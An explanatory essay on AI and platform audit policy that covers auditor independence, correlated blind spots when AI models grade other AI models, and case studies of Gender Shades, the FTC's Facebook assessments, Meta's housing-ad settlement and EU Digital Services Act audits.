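The failure of the old safeguards may be the most useful finding for AI policy. Gujarat had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client and a threat of decertification, yet auditors still falsely reported more than a quarter of the readings as compliant. An AI audit law with only those three measures could fail in the same way.

Back-checks also carry over, at least for repeatable tests. A second team could rerun a random 600 of the 3,000 self-harm conversations and, at the reported failure rate of 0.6%, would expect three or four failures. Finding 15 would be very unlikely by chance, and the auditor would have to explain the difference. The developer would need to keep the tested version available. A judgement that a company's board takes safety seriously is much harder to back-check, because two honest auditors could interview the same directors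 and disagree.

The market for AI audits is also far smaller than Gujarat's, where the experiment had 42 audit firms and hundreds of similar plants in its first year. There are only a few frontier developers, and few organisations can audit them, so a random draw might include only two or three names. A new auditor would also have much more to learn about an AI company than about a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about the client takes a lot of work. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a factory down. Without a comparable authority over AI developers, more truthful audits might change much less.

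### Taking the choice away from the company

If a regulator assigns the auditor, the company can no longer pick a favorable one or dismiss one that reports bad news. But the regulator may have its own preferences. A government might appoint a lenient auditor to help its national AI companies succeed, or a hostile one to hurt a company it dislikes. Choosing at random from a list of qualified firms without conflicts of interest would limit the influence of both the company and the regulator, even if the list were short.

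Under a pooled-fee system, developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay each auditor a rate fixed in advance. This breaks the direct financial link between company and auditor, but it does little if the company still picks the auditor, since audit firms would compete for work by being agreeable. If auditors are assigned without a fixed fee, an underpaid auditor may skip the work. The two remedies should therefore be used together. In Gujarat, the back-checks also made secret side payments harder. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026, before the present one becomes entrenched.

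Mandatory rotation makes a company change its auditor after a set number of years. An auditor who will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it, and a successor may find what the first one missed. Three former SEC chairmen supported the idea after Enron, but Congress required only the lead partner to rotate, within the same firm. But auditors in Gujarat misreported despite a three-year limit. If the company picks each successor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Rotation also discards the auditor's knowledge of the client, a serious loss when few audit firms have any. A company may also change auditors by choice, as X has under the EU's yearly platform audits. The reason may be innocent, or the company may be shopping for a more lenient auditor.

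### A small pool of auditors

Few people can test a frontier model properly, and many of those who can have worked for the companies that build them. Some still hold shares in those companies. An auditor who holds shares in the company under audit gains from a favourable opinion, and one who holds shares in a rival might gain from an unfavourable one. The shares can be hard to sell, because a private company's shares may have no ready market.

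A cooling-off period stops people from moving straight between a company and its auditor. It should apply in both directions, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company next year may be as reluctant to offend it as someone who left it last year. But a long ban could exclude many of the people qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, with someone else leading the audit. They would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. This seems a sensible compromise as long as the lead auditor understands the technical work well enough to challenge it, because otherwise the former employee would in effect be running the audit.

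Disclosing an auditor's financial ties is easy and can help readers decide how far to trust its opinion, but it does not remove the ties. According to Multinational Monitor's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*, the SEC had considered banning firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited before Enron collapsed. After pressure from the accounting industry and senators, it settled for making companies disclose the fees. The public therefore knew that Enron had paid Andersen $27 million for consulting, but the disclosure did not improve Andersen's auditing.

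Some professions also consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialised AI auditor could hardly avoid exceeding that limit. A large accounting firm could easily stay below it, but that would be weak evidence of independence. Enron's payments were a tiny share of the billions of dollars Andersen earned each year, though they presumably mattered much more to the partners who handled the account.

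An auditor can also refuse payment, as METR does, but someone still has to pay its staff, and donors may have strong views about AI or money invested in it. The developer can also decline to invite the reviewer back, which is a serious threat to an organisation that needs inside access. Donors could fund a few reviews of the leading companies, but probably not regular audits of hundreds of smaller ones. Unpaid review is most valuable as a second opinion on paid audits, especially if the reviewer has a right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

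### Checking the auditor's work

Accreditation is a formal check, by a recognised body, that an auditor is competent and has rules for handling conflicts of interest. Some US states are now creating registries or licences for AI auditors. Accreditation can keep out firms that know nothing about AI, but Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates and still reported false numbers. Strict requirements could also shut out small research groups and protect established firms.

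An "auditor of auditors" goes further by examining finished audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could read an auditor's notes, rerun some tests and ask why a worrying result is missing from the final report. Auditors who expect an inspection have a reason to do the work even when the client would prefer they didn't.

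The PCAOB's recent history shows that such a body would need protection from political pressure. If politicians can replace its board and cut its budget, they can weaken every audit it oversees without changing any audit rule. A fixed levy on developers would make its income more secure, and staggered terms would make its board harder to replace all at once. It should also publish how it selects audits and when its board overrules an inspector, with company secrets removed. Without that information, the public would find its results as hard to interpret as the accounting firms' 8%.

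### Grading independence when AI audits AI

Auditors of AI systems increasingly use other AI systems to write test questions, read logs and grade replies. This creates a non-financial kind of dependence. Suppose an assistant fails to recognise a slang term for suicide and replies cheerfully. If the auditor grades the conversation with a model from the same family, that model may not know the term either and may mark the reply as safe.

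*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. The "principal" is whoever controls the auditor. The "substrate" is the technology an AI system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools and filters.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what technology do auditor and auditee share? | Evidence: who could have altered it? |
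|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model and version, instructions, filters and tools | The audited system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Another version of the model, with shared tools, filters or hosting | The provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service; the model, vendor and tools differ | Nobody without detection once the record exists, because it is signed and outsiders hold proof of it |
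| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component; key checks also work without the auditee's help | Nobody without detection, even while the system creates the record, unless the secure hardware itself fails |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that a dishonest company needs only one weak point. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore score 0 if it used the auditee's own model and relied on the system's account of itself.

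The case for the substrate scale rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose the audited system and the AI auditor each miss a given fault with probability p, and ρ measures how closely their misses coincide, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then:

> P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the company's own checks and the auditor's each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If their misses are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), both miss the same 10%, and the auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. That implies a ρ of about 0.44, at which both would miss about 5% of faults. Using a different company's model therefore helps, but less than it would if the misses were unrelated. The figure is only a rough guide, because those judges scored pieces of text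 rather than conducting audits.

The paper also estimates what share of missed faults different arrangements would uncover against an adversary who picks the weakest point. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model family, with tamper-evident records, would uncover 8.9%. An internal team with unrelated technology and even stronger records would uncover 51.6%. These percentages come from a mathematical model with assumed inputs, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating them as real detection rates. One assumption is that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. If commercial pressure reduced that to 10%, the team's figure would fall to about 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's. The calculation also leaves out faults that human auditors find for themselves. The estimates are a good reason to ask which AI model an auditor used, but not to prefer internal audits.

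The scales also have gaps, since an unpaid reviewer who needs the company's invitation fits neither grade 2 nor grade 3 on the principal scale. Arrangements with the same overall grade can also differ widely. Those with grade 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the paper's own calculations, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three scores. They would cap the substrate grade at 1 when either side withholds details of its technology. They would let AI systems gather evidence and suggest explanations, but the opinion would have to be signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it.

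Suppose a developer pays an outside firm to audit its assistant, and the firm evaluates the replies with another vendor's model and separate tools, using logs that the developer could edit. The audit scores 2, 2 and 1, for an overall grade of 1. If the developer signed each record as the assistant created it and gave proof to an outside party, the overall grade would rise to 2, even with the same firm and fee. A grade of 3 would require, among other things, that someone other than the developer choose and pay the firm.

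## From a finding to a consequence

Even an audit with the highest grade for independence changes nothing until somebody acts on the report. In the self-harm example, finding the 5% failure rate in long conversations would help nobody if the contract let the company keep the report to itself.

### Who receives the finding and who has to answer

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in a draft, but no influence over its conclusions. The full report would then go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. This protects secrets, but a company that can decide what counts as secret could delete the 5% figure as commercially sensitive. The contract can prevent this by guaranteeing the auditor's right to publish the scope, the opinion and the failure rate,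 and by limiting deletions to listed items, such as the exact messages that bypass a safeguard.

A useful rule also names the person who must answer the finding, sets a deadline and states what happens if no answer comes. In the self-harm example, the head of the product might have 30 days to fix the failures or explain in writing why not. If they did neither, the auditor would inform the regulator. The EU's platform rules similarly require a platform to respond to its auditor's recommendations in an "audit implementation report". Without such a rule, the company can leave a finding unanswered until the next audit repeats it or a journalist gets a copy.

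### Publicity and the face-analysis companies

*Gender Shades*, the 2018 MIT project, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies the results and then published them with the companies' names. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos.

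Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

Such a large improvement in so short a time is good evidence that the audit made the companies act. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because the first round did not include them and they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew that the researchers had used portraits of members of parliament, and knew which ones, so they may have improved most on pictures of that kind. IBM's remaining error rate was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's,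 so publicity did not bring every named company up to the same standard.

These figures are now out of date, but later tests showed that the wider problem remained. In December 2019, NIST reported on 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Most performed worse for some demographic groups. When the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, although a few of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. Companies had fixed the widely reported fault in guessing a person's sex, but much of the industry still had similar faults in other tasks.

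Publicity probably works best when a company has a reputation to protect and the fault is easy to explain and cheap to fix. For example, better training data could improve face analysis considerably. A flaw that keeps users on an app for longer is harder to correct through publicity, because the fix keeps costing the company money after press coverage ends.

### The privacy assessments that missed Cambridge Analytica

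A regulator can threaten a company with more than embarrassment, but only if the audit finds the problem. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, settled a case against Facebook with an order requiring an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years. Facebook's assessor was the accounting firm PwC.

Between 2014 and 2016, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. *FOIA Cases*, by the US privacy group EPIC, says the assessments covered this period. Facebook knew about the misuse by the time of PwC's 2017 report. PwC nevertheless found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of the report under freedom of information law.

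The wording of PwC's opinion helps explain the miss. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* quotes PwC as basing its conclusion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", so PwC judged Facebook against a programme that Facebook itself had described. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* recounts that Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, called such assessments circular. An assessor can rely on a company's assertion that its programme is reasonable to certify that it is.

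MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* describes two more weaknesses. The company being assessed chose the standard and could change it between assessments, as Facebook did. The professional rules that PwC followed required only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, so written policies often counted as evidence. An assessor could confirm that Facebook had a rule against app developers selling users' data, and that staff had read it, without checking where the data went.

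The reports also had little effect on the regulator. EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* notes that the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. The agency confirmed an investigation in March 2018, days after newspapers published a whistleblower's account of Cambridge Analytica. PwC's next assessment, which covered 2017 to 2019, did fault the company. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC found mismanaged privacy training and inadequate vetting of new products. The same firm had reached a very different conclusion under the same order before the scandal. Public scrutiny may have made it stricter or shown it where to look.

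In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the rules for the assessor. Under the new order, as FTC (2019) describes it, the assessor must base its assessments on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing rather than mainly on what managers say. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the firm that does the work. These changes address the circular evidence and part of the problem of who chooses the auditor. They seem to have made a difference, since the FTC cited gaps found by the new assessor when proposing further restrictions in May 2023, including a ban on profiting from minors' data. Meta, as Facebook was by then called, fought the proposal in court, so even a finding that reached a regulator took years to lead to any change users would notice.

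### A formula for housing advertisements

In 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements. Journalists, civil-rights groups and academics had already shown that Meta's software could deliver an ad mostly to one sex or race even when the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. The penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* case page. This was a trivial amount for Meta, so the settlement's effect depended on what the company had to build and on a court's power to supervise it.

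Meta built a Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers an ad's bids in the automatic auction for each user's attention until the audience is better balanced. The two sides agreed to measure the result as follows:

> Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of | eligible share − delivered share |

A group's delivered share is its share of Meta's showings of the ad. Its eligible share is its share of all ads, from any advertiser, that Meta showed in the past 30 days to people who fit the advertiser's chosen audience. Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but women receive 62% of the showings of an ad for a flat. The variance is ½ × (12% + 12%), or 12%, so Meta would have to move 12 of every 100 showings from women to men to match their eligible shares. For race, the formula uses four categories, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes because it does not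 record users' race.

Perfect balance on every ad would be unrealistic, so the settlement set targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads with a variance of at most 10% or 5%. The targets rose in stages during 2023. The table lists the targets for ads that Meta showed at least 300 times, and the results that Meta's outside reviewer confirmed for two later periods.

| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
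|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and that the Justice Department accepted. It reported every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta had supplied, so it is unsurprising that its coverage figures matched Meta's to the last decimal place on every measure.

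As a more searching test, Guidehouse also invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, ran them through its own version of the calculation and had Meta run them through the company's system. Guidehouse had no access to individual records, but questions about the results led Meta to find and fix a fault in how it sampled the eligible audience. Guidehouse reported in March 2024 that only about 90% of samples in late 2023 contained at least three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. By the middle of 2024, more than 99.9% did. Guidehouse estimated how far the fault could have inflated the results and concluded that Meta had still met its targets.

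The court's main contribution was its power to enforce the process. Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and the Justice Department noted when it announced the targets that the court would settle disputes over what that included. A judge can order a company to hand over data that it could otherwise keep from a private auditor indefinitely.

### What an independent test of the housing settlement found

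Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical ads as ordinary advertisers. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares by averaging the results of their own housing-labelled ads, so the low variance with the system is partly a product of the method. Even so, the system evidently changed who saw the ads in the direction the settlement intended.

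The settlement did not measure how the change affected the reach and price of ads. Ads under the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six closer comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the ad, so the gap shrank without either group gaining. Guidehouse could not have noticed this because it received no information on costs. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, for less money. The lost reach and added expense therefore resulted from Meta's design and were not necessary for fairness.

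The researchers also found gaps in the formula itself. It counts showings, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero. It also gives every ad the same weight, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target for race on ads with more than 1,000 showings while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all showings. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the reviewer was not asked to check. The researchers propose counting the people reached and setting separate targets for large and small advertisers.

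Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. When Imana and colleagues ran the same hair-product ad under different labels, Black users made up 43–44% of the audience with the housing label, 55–60% with the job or credit label, and 60–65% with no label. They tested only one ad, with three repeats, so the exact figures could shift. But the system worked well for housing ads, for which a court had set a numerical target, and barely worked for job and credit ads, where Meta had only promised to use it.

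Court supervision also ends. The settlement ran to 27 June 2026 and does not require Meta to keep meeting the targets after that date.

### A remedy plan in confidence

Two months later, Meta agreed to another court-approved audit, this time over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. Under its settlement with attorneys general from most US states and territories, the company will be independently audited for five years and pay up to $17.1 billion. About $5 billion of that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. A federal judge entered final judgment the day of the settlement, as MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports.

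Many of the criteria are measurable. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a duty to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The auditor's task will be wider than Guidehouse's. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*, the auditor and the states will check whether Meta makes the changes and whether they work as intended.

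According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta must write a plan to correct any "material weakness" the settlement's auditor identifies, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the auditor, who can see raw data and internal documents, question staff and take concerns directly to the committee.

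If the auditor found that Meta responded to only 70% of reports within six hours, Meta would have to produce a plan. If the plan failed, the states could ask the judge to enforce the settlement. This process is much shorter than the one in the Cambridge Analytica case, but much will depend on what counts as material. If teenagers dismissed the prompts to take a break within a second, Meta could say that it had provided the prompts as agreed and treat any advice about redesigning them as optional.

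Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would not learn the 70% figure, and researchers could not test it as Imana and colleagues tested Guidehouse's. Confidentiality may make Meta's staff franker with the auditor, and some of the data will concern children. Those reasons justify withholding particular details, but not the response rate. Without publicity, any consequence for Meta depends on whether six busy offices read the reports and are willing to go back to court.

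### Insurers and buyers

Companies can also face consequences without a regulator if an audit affects what they pay for insurance or whether they win contracts. Suppose an insurer charges an AI developer $2 million a year to cover claims over harmful advice, but $1.3 million if the developer passes an audit that costs $500,000. The developer saves $200,000 by getting audited. The insurer also wants the auditor to be strict, since it pays when the auditor misses something. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL in the 1890s for much the same reason.

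This works only if the developer needs insurance that covers AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to let insurers exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require companies that sell frontier AI to the state to have explicit cover for those risks. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products and would gain from that requirement. The argument is also limited because insurers care about harms that lead to successful claims, and a family that never learns what a chatbot said to their son will not make a claim.

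The same paper recommends that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A buyer does not have to prove that a company broke the law, since it can choose another product. A hospital group could refuse any assistant without a recent audit, which would get the vendor's attention faster than most regulators could. But buyers mainly protect themselves. The hospital would ask about medical errors, not about teenagers who use the consumer app at night and have no institutional buyer to demand audits for them. No evidence yet on AI insurance or procurement compares with the evidence on publicity or court supervision, so for now the case for them rests on plausible incentives and on experience in other industries.

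### Which audits lead to accountability

In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and regulators, and judged that only some of them lead to accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) highlights two of their observations. The first is that audits outside academia often lead to sanctions or changes, as when the UK's data-protection regulator fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. The second is that auditors who only ask how to assess a system tend to achieve less than those who also decide why they are assessing it and what should happen afterwards.

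The difference between academics and regulators arises partly because a regulator starts with the power to fine. Academic audits are no less important. *Gender Shades* was an academic project, and outside research helped to build the case against Meta's housing ads. Unlike many technical papers, *Gender Shades* had a plan for using its result. The researchers chose companies that customers would recognise, warned the companies, named them and tested them again.

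The cases here suggest a similar lesson, though they are few and three of them involve the same company. Companies changed their products when they could clearly fail the criterion, when someone outside the company could produce or repeat the measurement, and when the finding reached people who could penalize the company for not acting. The housing settlement met all three conditions for housing ads but almost none of them for job ads. PwC's 2017 assessment reached a powerful regulator, but the criterion and much of the evidence came from Facebook, so the regulator had no finding to act on. Repeating the measurement may be the most neglected condition. A company can announce a fix within days, but only a second test can show whether it worked.

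### Testing the charge of audit washing

*Can AI be Accountable?* uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that powerful interests use to create a false impression of accountability. The term implies both that an audit was weak and that the company gained protection from it. Critics often prove that the audit was weak but only assume that it protected the company.

PwC's 2017 assessment was plainly a weak check on Facebook's conduct, but it is less certain whether it protected the company. The FTC brought no charges for six years while it received favourable assessments, and a clean report gives officials a reason to work on something else. But the FTC was also short of staff for privacy work and may have done no more without the assessments. Facebook was also fined $5 billion despite the clean opinion. The evidence fits a delay in enforcement better than immunity from it, though the delay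 benefited Facebook and harmed 87 million users.

The charge of audit washing fits the housing reviews less well. They were narrow, and Meta paid for them, but they measured something real, and the underlying system reduced racial imbalance. The Justice Department also published the reports and the formula, which is how outsiders found the gaps. Meta would be audit washing if it cited those reports as proof that its advertising in general was fair, because Guidehouse never examined job or credit ads. A company can therefore turn even an honest audit into audit washing by the way it advertises the results. Auditors can guard against this by keeping the right to correct the company in public.

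Weak audits are more dangerous when a clean opinion carries legal benefits, such as the liability shields some lawmakers have proposed, because they would then give the company legal protection. Before relying on an audit method, a regulator can check whether a company that was behaving badly would fail. It could give auditors the records of a past failure, with the names removed, and see how many notice the problem. An assessor who read only Facebook's policies from 2016 would probably have passed the company again.

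## The yearly audit under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year and publish the result. Companies have published two full rounds of these audits and part of a third. The reports show how a compulsory audit works when the company chooses the auditor. OpenAI will soon have to commission a DSA audit for ChatGPT.

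### From designation to a possible fine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). The list includes social networks, marketplaces, app stores, pornography sites and Wikipedia. Nearly half of the companies on it are not American (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

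A designated company has four months to comply with extra duties, the most important of which are in Articles 34 and 35. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, elections and fundamental rights. It must then take reasonable and effective measures against those risks.

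Article 37 requires the company to hire an outside auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks the risk assessment and the other duties that the DSA places on the service, including whether people get a receipt when they report a post. If the company has signed an official code of conduct, the auditor also checks whether it is following the code. Unless the audit opinion is fully positive, the auditor must also recommend changes. The company then has a month to write an "audit implementation report", which explains how it will carry out the recommendations or why it will not. It must publish both reports and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit, but it can remove confidential details.

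A negative audit carries no penalty of its own. The Commission may take it into account when deciding whether to request information or open an investigation. An investigation can end in binding commitments or a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

The audit cycle is slow. The Commission designated X in April 2023, X's first audited year began that August, and the public could not read the audit until late November 2024. X's risk assessment for 2023 took as long to appear. The Commission had presumed the assessment was confidential, and on 15 November 2024 the European Ombudsman provisionally called that presumption maladministration. X published the assessment twelve days later.

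### What the audit rules demand

The DSA bars an auditor that sold the company related services in the previous year, that has audited it for more than ten years in a row, or whose fee depends on the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to check these conditions before it signs a contract. Related services include software development, staff training, outsourced content moderation and one-off private tests of compliance. The firm that audits the company's accounts may still do the DSA audit. The contract must be annexed to the audit report, so readers can see what the two sides agreed. But the company picks and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

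The rules give auditors broad access. Before the audit starts, the company must describe its internal controls, the processes and tests it uses to comply with the law, and hand over its past measurements. The auditor can then demand any data needed for the audit, including personal data, and can use the company's computer systems and test environments, question its staff and visit its offices. The company may not influence the choice of methods or samples.

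The auditor begins by estimating three risks for each duty: that the service breaches it, that the company's controls fail to catch the breach, and that the auditor fails to notice. The higher the risks, the more evidence the auditor needs. The auditor must always test the company's controls, but must test the service itself, including its algorithms, only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or judges such tests necessary. Tests of the service can include scraping, simulated environments and deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard.

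The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence, without giving a percentage. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. For example, a company that complies but could improve its record-keeping would get a positive conclusion with comments. A negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative.

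This last rule makes the overall opinion a poor measure of progress. Suppose a service has 50 duties, each with an independent 11% chance of a negative conclusion. The chance of at least one negative conclusion is 1 − 0.89⁵⁰, or 99.7%. If the company nearly halves the chance for each duty, to 6%, the overall opinion will still be negative about 95% of the time. The conclusions on the separate duties are a better measure of whether a service has improved.

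### Results of the first three rounds

Most of the available counts come from KPMG, which sells DSA audits and audited TikTok and AliExpress in the first round. KPMG has an interest in showing that the audits work, but the audit reports are public, so anyone can check its figures. The table uses KPMG's later study, *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
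|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Separate duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Separate duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Separate duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, an earlier article by KPMG staff in Compact, counted 18 of the 19 first-round results as negative, with Wikipedia the only exception. The difference from the later study's count is probably due to the two reports which that study lists as having no overall opinion. KPMG (2025) found remarks of some kind in all 19 reports, including Wikipedia's.

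The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may not mean that compliance improved. The three percentages in each round add up to 100, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on up to 20% of the duties at some services. If an auditor stops judging a duty that the company used to fail, the share of negative conclusions falls even though the company has not improved. The second round also included four new services, so the two rounds cover different groups.

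The overall opinions are also not entirely reliable. In the second round, only Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat had favourable results. Neither report stated an overall opinion, so KPMG inferred both from the conclusions on separate duties. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. The method may partly explain this change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty within the article.

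The worst results in the second round were for the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors found 43% of services non-compliant, up from 15% a year earlier. By contrast, negative conclusions on recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a feed, fell from between 13% and 25% to zero.

The third round was still incomplete when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed it on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so there are no comparable totals yet. Its scope is wider, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists the additions, including a code of conduct on disinformation, new rules on researchers' access to data, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors.

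Most companies now compare their own child-protection measures with those guidelines, which gives auditors a standard the companies did not write. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, assessed the company's reasoning as well as its paperwork, rejected the argument, and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had not changed its policy in the year since the first negative finding.

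### Duties that auditors declined to judge

Many auditors gave no conclusion on the duties that mattered most to the regulator. In the first round, the accounting firm EY left out 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG left out six in its audit of TikTok. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the German lawyer Daniel Holznagel attributes these gaps to the fact that the Commission was already investigating the companies over those provisions.

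The auditors explained that the Commission might hold significant evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, recommends this approach in a position paper. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, John Albert suspects that auditors also want to avoid the legal or professional trouble they could face if they cleared a company shortly before the Commission condemned it.

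The regulation lets auditors withhold a conclusion if they cannot reach reasonable assurance, as long as they explain why. But EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY had the access it needed to form its own view. Someone else may always hold evidence an auditor has not seen. Holznagel adds that an open investigation should count as grounds for reasonable doubt, which would require the auditor to do more testing under the regulation.

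KPMG's first audit of TikTok did not judge whether the service kept minors safe. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect them, as MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports. KPMG also declined to judge AliExpress's handling of systemic risk in the first round, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In both cases, the audit might have warned the public earlier if it had reached a conclusion. In the second round, auditors still reached no conclusion on risk assessment for 18% of services.

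### Benchmarks written by the audited company

The DSA often uses words such as "promptly", "frequently" and "without undue delay", which somebody has to define before the duties that contain them can be audited. In EY's audit of Facebook, Meta defined them. Under their contract, this was Meta's job, and EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel could not find one instance in which EY interpreted the law for itself or told Meta that a definition was too weak.

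Meta defined some of the law's terms in its own favor. It took "without undue delay" in handling complaints to mean within 72 hours. The law also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the person's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts this threshold can confirm that Facebook suspends everyone who reaches it, even if the threshold is much too high.

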